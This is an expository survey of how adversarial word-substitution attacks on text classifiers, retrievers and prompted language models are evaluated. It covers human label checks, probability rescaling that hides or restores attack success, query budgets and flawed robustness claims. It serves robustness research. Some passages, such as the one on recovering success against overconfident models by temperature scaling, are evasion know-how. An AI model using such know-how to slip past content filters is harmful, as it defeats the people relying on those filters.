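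These ratings measure only meaning, and a text can lose some of its meaning but keep its label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, measured both meaning and labels with 378 participants. The texts had at most 50 words and came from three sets of film and business reviews. Nine word-level attacks had altered some of them to fool DistilBERT. Each participant labelled five altered texts and five unrelated originals in mixed order, then said whether each had been written by a person or altered by a computer. In a later part of the study, participants saw altered texts beside their originals and rated how well the meaning had survived.

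The table covers the six attacks that also appear in BODEGA, one of them in a faster version.

| Texts | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic (faster version) | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
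| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Dyrmishi and colleagues emphasise that readers gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original. Readers also mislabelled 11% of the untouched texts, so the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

TextFooler's altered texts kept their original label almost as often as the unaltered texts, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. BERT-Attack's texts kept theirs much less often, and readers labeling BAE's texts did little better than guessing. BERT-Attack and BAE both take candidate words from a language model, which can suggest opposites, whereas TextFooler uses word embeddings that were adjusted to avoid them.

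BERT-Attack's lead over TextFooler in BODEGA may therefore consist partly of false successes. The effect on the 27% gap between Gemma and BERT is less clear, because that figure concerns refuted claims, which a random swap seldom makes true. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only sentiment, so their rates may not carry over to fact-checking.

The number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label, although heavier edits made texts less clear and more suspicious. One badly chosen word can reverse the sentiment of a short review, so a low percentage of changed words is weak evidence that a short text has kept its label.

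Someone trying to evade a filter has to consider more than the label. A review that still reads as positive but mentions a "sappy motorbike" may count as a classifier error yet be useless to its author. Readers suspected 60% of the altered texts, so many would also fail if a person looked at them after the filter. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), an earlier evaluation that combined automatic measures with human judgements, similarly found that most attacks fool their targets, but often with unnatural language and without properly preserving the label.

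### LBA's texts, judged by GPT-4o and by people

Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label the texts that LBA and four older label-only attacks had made against BERT, then calculated a consistency rate, the share of texts that received their original label. In a separate test, they took 50 originals from each of two datasets, altered them with each attack, and had ten volunteers label the sentiment. The table gives the percentage of texts that received their original label.

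| Texts | MR: GPT-4o | MR: people | IMDB: GPT-4o | IMDB: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered originals | 91.5% | not measured | 93.3% | not measured |
| Genetic search (Maheshwary and colleagues) | 60.6% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 64.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.1% | 66.0% | 88.8% | 88.6% |
| LeapAttack | 65.5% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| HQA-Attack | 62.4% | 65.2% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| LBA | 66.2% | 70.4% | 91.9% | 90.6% |

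On short reviews, GPT-4o gave the original label to 92% of the originals but only 66% of LBA's versions. A simpler explanation for this drop than example transfer is that many of the altered reviews no longer clearly express the original opinion. People had almost as much trouble with such texts, even though no one had designed them to fool people.

The size of each effect depends on how accurately the volunteers would have labelled the original texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 88.8% accuracy on similar texts. At that rate, the volunteers' accuracy would have dropped by about 18 points, leaving about 7 points of GPT-4o's 25-point drop for transfer to explain. At 95%, the two drops would be about equal. At 80%, the volunteers' drop would be 10 points, and transfer could explain more than half of GPT-4o's drop.

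On full-length reviews, GPT-4o's rate fell only from 93.3% to 91.9% with LBA, and people gave the original label to 90.6% of the altered reviews. LBA changed only about 4% of the words, so most of the evidence for a long review's verdict remained. On most of these texts, BERT seems to have made a real error that neither people nor GPT-4o shared.

Length is only part of the explanation. AG's News items are also fairly short, but GPT-4o gave the original topic to 87.4% of LBA's versions, compared with 89.4% of the originals. It did so even though it rated only 16% of the altered items as fully understandable. The topic of a news item may survive changes that would obscure a review's sentiment.

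All ten pairs of figures from GPT-4o and people differ by no more than about four points, which supports the idea that both were responding to the same damage. But the two tests used texts made with different query budgets. GPT-4o was given texts made with 50 queries on MR and 400 on IMDB, while people were given texts made with 100 and 700. The edits people saw were slightly milder, because LBA changed 12.4% of the words in short reviews with the larger budget and 14.0% with the smaller one. If people had read the texts made with the smaller budget, their rate would probably have been somewhat lower than 70%, and so closer to GPT-4o's.

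The human samples are also small. With 50 texts, a rate of 70% has a margin of error of up to 13 points, depending on how much the volunteers agreed on each text. LBA's four-point lead over TextHoaxer on MR could therefore easily be due to chance.

An average also doesn't show which texts people misread. An accuracy of 70% could mean that all ten volunteers misread the same 15 of the 50 reviews, or that three of the ten misread every review. Similar averages also don't prove that GPT-4o and people misread the same texts. If GPT-4o gets 34 of 100 reviews wrong and people get 30 wrong, the number that only GPT-4o gets wrong could be anywhere from 4 to 34. Guo and colleagues would need to compare the answers text by text to separate errors caused by transfer from those caused by changed meaning.

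At the budget used in the human test, LBA succeeded against BERT on 94% of short reviews. Counting only the share of altered reviews that people gave the original label would lower this to about 66%. That is somewhat too strict, because people would have mislabelled some of the original reviews too. Adjusting for the 88.8% baseline raises the estimate to about 74%. By either estimate, most of the successful attacks on BERT kept the original label.

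No one ran the same check on texts altered to fool chat models. LBA had to change more of each short review to fool the GPT-4o variant than to fool BERT, so its successful attacks on that model probably include more reviews whose opinion had changed.

### What similarity scores miss

A year is a single token in a long text, but the truth of a claim can depend on it. Changing 1986 to 1987 edits one character in about 265, so the character similarity is over 0.99. BLEURT, BODEGA's measure of meaning, was trained partly on contradictions, so it should give such a change a lower score. The altered text still ranked among the 20 highest-scoring fact-checking texts.

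One likely reason is that, for fact-checking, BODEGA scores the evidence and the claim separately and takes the mean. If the altered claim had a BLEURT score of 0.70 and the untouched evidence had 1.00, the text would get 0.85. The evidence raises the score even though the altered claim reverses the correct answer. Averaging over sentences makes more sense for a news article, where no single sentence decides the label.

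Similarity scores can help rank attacks on the same kind of text, but they can't establish that a particular text is valid. Altered reviews from HQA-Attack on MR and from the genetic search on IMDB each had an average cosine similarity of about 0.85, and readers gave them the original label roughly 65% of the time. LBA's altered reviews on IMDB averaged 0.98, and readers gave them the original label about 91% of the time.

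Przybyła and colleagues also tried two other automatic measures and found no decisive evidence that either was better. They suggest adjusting the score to each type of text, so that it penalises a changed number more in a factual claim than in a long article, but people would first have to label many altered texts. When they later introduced TREPAT, they added a human comparison because automatic measures had matched human judgement poorly in the InCrediblAE competition.

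### A language model as the judge

A capable model can label thousands of altered texts at little expense, and GPT-4o's figures were close to those of the volunteers. If GPT-4o gives an altered review its original label, the original opinion is probably still recognisable. The opposite label is harder to interpret, because either the opinion has changed or GPT-4o has misclassified the review.

The problem is worst when the judge is also the target. An attack on GPT-4o succeeds only when GPT-4o gives a different label. If the same model then judged the successful texts with the same prompt, its consistency rate would be close to zero even if every text were valid. Guo and colleagues avoided this by having GPT-4o judge only texts made against BERT, but they also attacked a variant of GPT-4o in the same paper. The success of those attacks doesn't prove that GPT-4o is a bad judge, since some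 of the variant's new labels may have been correct.

Using a different model as the judge would only partly help, because adversarial texts also transfer between models. It would be safer to show the judge both versions and ask whether the change affects the correct label, because the attack was designed to disrupt a different task. The judge could still make the same mistakes as the target, so people would have to label a sample of the original and altered texts to measure the judge's error rate.

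## When a low success rate is a fault of the test

Altered texts that lose their original label make an attack look more successful than it is. An attack can also fail because of how the evaluator ran it, which makes a fragile model look robust. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) cut TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews from 80% to 39% just by rescaling a classifier's probabilities. The classifier still gave every text the same label, so the same altered reviews could fool it, but TextFooler no longer found most of them.

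### Probabilities that hide the effect of each word

Before the softmax function turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, one can divide all the scores by a number T, the temperature. If l_c is the score for class c, its probability is

P(c) = exp(l_c ÷ T) ÷ [exp(l_1 ÷ T) + … + exp(l_C ÷ T)]

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature pushes the largest probability towards 1, and a higher one pulls all of them towards the same value. The label never changes, because the same class always has the highest score.

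In an invented example, a classifier gives "a great little film" a score of 4 for positive and 1 for negative. With two classes, only the gap between the scores matters.

| Text | Gap between scores | Probability of positive, T = 1 | Probability of positive, T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a great little film" | 3 | 0.953 | 1 − 9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Without "great" | 1 | 0.731 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Without "little" | 2.5 | 0.924 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² |

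At a temperature of 1, deleting "great" lowers the probability by 0.22 and deleting "little" lowers it by 0.03, so TextFooler starts with "great". At a temperature of 0.05, deleting "great" lowers it by two billionths. Software usually stores these probabilities to about seven digits, so the original probability and the probabilities after each deletion all round to exactly 1. Both words then have an importance of zero, and the attacker can't tell which to replace first. When testing synonyms, it also can't tell one that almost flips the label from one that has no effect.

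Raina and colleagues checked this by ranking the words of each review twice, once with a classifier's ordinary probabilities and once with the overconfident ones. The two TextFooler rankings had an average correlation of 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rounding probably explains much of the difference, because with two classes and exact probabilities, changing the temperature couldn't reorder the words.

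The table shows what this did to four attacks on DeBERTa. The success rates come from the accuracies that Raina and colleagues report.

| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Overconfident classifier | Overconfident classifier, after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80% | 39% | 80% |
| PWWS | 77% | 33% | 77% |
| DeepWordBug | 77% | 26% | 76% |
| BAE | 65% | 58% | 65% |

The last column shows the results when the attacker corrects for the classifier's overconfidence. They use unaltered texts with known labels to find the temperature at which the classifier's probabilities best fit those labels. They run the attack on the rescaled probabilities, then submit the finished texts to the original classifier. This recovers almost all of the lost success. The correction needs the classifier's scores but no suspicious queries, because the texts used to set the temperature are ordinary.

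Making the classifier overconfident, which raised its average confidence from 97% to 99.98%, halved TextFooler's success rate. On AG's News, overconfidence cut the success rate from 66% to 10%. Extreme underconfidence, where all classes have nearly the same probability, lowered it to 37%.

Developers can cause this by accident. Raina and colleagues traced extreme confidence to a training step in one recent defence that rescales every update to the same size. With that defence, DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler was 57% on film reviews, compared with 18% for the ordinary classifier. Temperature scaling brought the defended classifier's accuracy down to 18% too, so the defence had hardly made it more robust to TextFooler. Example transfer would not have exposed the problem either, because the defended classifier still correctly classified 52% of the texts that TextFooler had made against the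 ordinary one.

The same problem may affect a more recent benchmark. Raina and colleagues propose a defence that trains the model at a high temperature, which forces it to push its scores further apart. After temperature scaling, this defence raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 19% to 27%. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested the same defence on the same film reviews and report a rise from 10% to 48%. They don't mention rescaling the probabilities before the attack. A model trained at a high temperature and then run at a temperature of 1 will be extremely confident, so part of the larger gain may not reflect real robustness. The two teams also trained at different temperatures, 200 and 10, which could account for some of the difference.

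Raina and colleagues tested only encoders and left larger decoders as an open question. The question matters for prompted classifiers because a chat model that has to answer with one word may put nearly all its probability on one label, and TextFooler would then fail for the reason in the example. An evaluator who runs the model can use the raw scores instead, but one who gets rounded probabilities from a commercial service can't recover the missing digits. Asking the model how confident it is may not help either, because if it always answers "Highest", the attacker can't tell which substitutions lower its confidence.

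A label-only attack is a useful check because it doesn't use probabilities. If it succeeds much more often than a score-based attack that has plenty of queries and the same similarity constraint, the probabilities probably explain the score-based attack's low success rate.

### A search that stops too soon

An attack can also fail because it stops too early, even when it gets useful feedback. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score texts instead of sorting them into classes. One kind is a retriever, which finds passages that match a search query. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until the retriever ranks it first.

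The team trained one retriever normally and another adversarially against crude edits, such as typos and deleted or repeated words. They then attacked both with edits of this kind, using a smaller and a larger beam search. In the smaller search, the attacker kept the 8 best versions of the passage, tried 8 variants of each, and repeated this for up to 128 steps. The larger search used 16 versions, 16 variants of each, and up to 512 steps.

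| Search | Most variants tested per passage | Success against ordinary retriever | Success against trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Larger | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Adversarial training appears to prevent almost nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed when tested with the smaller search, but it prevents about two in ten when tested with the larger one.

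The training did make the attack slower. With the larger search, the attack took an average of 63 steps against the ordinary retriever and 263 against the trained one, counting each failure as 512 steps. Successful attacks on the trained retriever took about 193 steps on average, so a limit of 128 would have cut off many of them.

The training gave almost no protection against word replacement. Tamber and colleagues also ran an attack in which a language model suggests the new words, as in BERT-Attack. With the larger search, this attack succeeded on practically every passage against both retrievers, and the training raised the average number of steps only from 34 to 46. The same attack succeeded 90% to 95% of the time against three reward models, which are fine-tuned decoders that score a chatbot's answers. These had 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter model was the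 hardest to fool.

These figures don't carry over directly to word-substitution attacks on classifiers. The attacker doesn't need to preserve the meaning of an irrelevant passage, so they can turn half of it into gibberish. In one published example, the passage reached first place after 407 edits. An attacker who may use only close synonyms runs out of acceptable changes much sooner, after which a larger budget doesn't help.

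Still, the attacks on classifiers often stop well before that point. Formento and colleagues raised their success rate against Llama 3 from 20% to 33% by trying more synonyms per word. BERT-Attack's success rate of zero on long news articles was due entirely to its cap of 50 queries.

A low success rate under a realistic query cap is a valid result about an attacker with that cap. To claim that the model itself is robust, an evaluator would have to raise the cap until the success rate stops rising. This matters most when comparing two models, because stopping earlier favours whichever model takes more queries to fool.

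### Leaving out models with low clean accuracy

Wang and Lin compared defences on four encoders and six datasets. They left out generative models, mainly because these classify unaltered texts worse than fine-tuned encoders do, so a low attack success rate against them would be misleading. The table gives the clean accuracies they cite, some from earlier papers. In MRPC, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

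| Model | SST-2 | MR | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 91.5% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 93.8% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 95.2% | 90.7% | 87.9% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, no examples | 85.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 89.5% | 83.8% | 76.9% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | – | 86.5% | 67.2% |
| Mistral 7B, five examples | – | 88.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, five examples | 98.0% | – | 76.0% |

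A classifier can have a low attack success rate because it ignores the text. If it answers "positive" to every review in a dataset with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its clean accuracy is 50%. No attack can change its answer, so the attack success rate is 0% and its accuracy under attack is also 50%. Fine-tuned BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on MR was 4% in the same benchmark, so anyone who looked only at the results under attack would prefer the useless classifier to BERT.

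But the problem is obvious from the clean accuracy of 50%. That is a reason to report clean accuracy next to the success rate, which doesn't require leaving any model out.

The table also includes cases where generative models did better than encoders. On MR, Mistral with five examples in its prompt did slightly better than BERT and RoBERTa. On SST-2, GPT-3.5 did better than all three encoders, although its scores are all even percentages, which suggests a sample of about 50 texts. The encoders are clearly ahead only on MRPC. All the generative models here date from 2024 or earlier.

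Wang and Lin also argue that a prompted model's results depend on the wording of the prompt, which makes fair comparisons difficult. For example, with no examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B classified 92% of AG's News items correctly for Raina and colleagues but 66% for Formento and colleagues, who asked it for a list of 20 guesses. The two teams may have used different versions of Mistral, but the prompt probably accounts for much of the 26-point gap. A low clean accuracy may therefore reflect how the evaluator used the model.

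The strongest reason for testing prompted classifiers is that people use them. Someone who has no labelled examples can't fine-tune BERT, and an attacker will target whatever classifier is in place, whether or not benchmarks include it. Wang and Lin themselves suggest that future work should test decoders.

Evaluators can also make the comparison fairer by attacking only the texts that both models classify correctly. Suppose an encoder gets 92 of 100 texts right, a prompted model gets 80 right, and both get the same 76 right. The 16 texts that only the encoder gets right are probably harder than average, and the encoder may classify them with less confidence. Including them could raise the attack's success rate against the encoder simply because the encoder was more accurate.

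### A 0% success rate against RoBERTa

*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* reports that TextFooler succeeded 93.75% of the time against BERT and never against Flan-T5, and that BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa. It concludes that Flan-T5 and RoBERTa are remarkably resilient, but the details don't support this conclusion.

The samples are tiny. In the TextFooler test, BERT classified 48 of 100 short texts correctly, and the attack fooled it on 45 of those. RoBERTa classified 7 of 20 texts correctly, so its 0% attack success rate is based on seven failed attacks. Another table in the paper gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 20% instead of 35%, which would mean only four attacks.

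If RoBERTa is as easy to fool as other studies found, seven failures in a row are more likely to come from a fault in the setup than from chance. At a true success rate of 80%, the probability of seven straight failures is 0.2⁷, or about one in 78,000. The failures alone are compatible with a true rate as high as 35%, at which an attack would fail seven times running about 5% of the time.

The clean accuracies support the same conclusion. The paper reports that BERT scored 48% on SST-2, which has two classes, so guessing would do about as well. Wang and Lin's fine-tuned BERT reached 91.5%. The paper describes its models as pretrained and doesn't mention fine-tuning them on film reviews. If BERT's output layer was untrained, its labels were arbitrary, and the attack's 94% success rate shows only that arbitrary labels are easy to change.

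In the smaller tests, BERT, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa all have a clean accuracy of 35% in at least one table. That would happen if all three gave the same label to every text and 7 of the 20 texts had that label. If RoBERTa and Flan-T5 gave that label no matter which words were changed, no attack could succeed against them. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't list the models' answers.

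It is also unclear which task RoBERTa was tested on. The paper says it was SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset in which the model finds an answer in a passage instead of choosing a class. But the inputs averaged 8.7 words, the same as in BERT-Attack's test on BERT, so they may have been film reviews. Either RoBERTa was answering questions, and the paper compares models on different tasks, or it was classifying sentiment and did no better than guessing.

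The paper doesn't explain how it obtained the probabilities TextFooler needs from Flan-T5, which writes its answers as text. If a script gave the written label a probability of 1, every word's importance would be zero unless deleting that word changed the label. TextFooler would then have almost nothing to guide its search, as happens with an extremely overconfident classifier.

The attacker makes the 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa, so they measure the effort needed to attack the model. The paper also wrongly treats them as a sign that robust models need a lot of computing power to defend.

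Larger studies found that RoBERTa is about as easy to fool as BERT. The table gives BERT's figure first and RoBERTa's second.

| Study | Dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin | SST-2 | TextFooler | 91.5% / 93.8% | 92.8% / 91.7% |
| Wang and Lin | MR | TextFooler | 85.6% / 88.7% | 95.4% / 92.4% |
| Raina and colleagues | MR | TextFooler | 85.1% / 88.3% | 75.3% / 80.7% |
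| Raina and colleagues | MR | BAE | 85.1% / 88.3% | 64.1% / 63.2% |
| *Differential Robustness* | Unclear | BERT-Attack | 35% / 35% or 20% | 100% / 0% |

Wang and Lin used the full test sets of 1,821 and 1,066 reviews. Neither of the larger studies ran BERT-Attack, but BAE, a similar attack, succeeded about as often on RoBERTa as on BERT.

### What a comparison should report

A study that compares encoders with large language models should report at least the following:

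- For each model, how many texts the evaluator submitted, how many the model classified correctly, and how many of those the attack flipped. Readers can then work out the clean accuracy, the success rate and the margin of error.
- The exact version of each model and either its fine-tuning data or the full prompt, including any examples. For a prompted model, this includes the sampling temperature and the rule that turns a written answer into a label.
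- What the attack could see (raw scores, rounded probabilities or only labels), how confident the model was on average, and the success rate after temperature scaling where scores are available.
- Success rates at several query budgets, with failed attacks included in the average number of queries. A claim of robustness needs at least one budget large enough that the success rate has stopped rising.
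- Success rates on the texts that both models classified correctly, with the same attack, the same number of candidates per word and the same similarity constraint.
- How often a prompted model changes its label when it gets the same unaltered text twice.
- Labels from human readers for a sample of the successful altered texts and their originals.
- The result of running the same code on a fine-tuned BERT. On short film reviews, TextFooler without a query cap should succeed roughly 75% to 95% of the time. If it doesn't, a zero against another model probably comes from the code.
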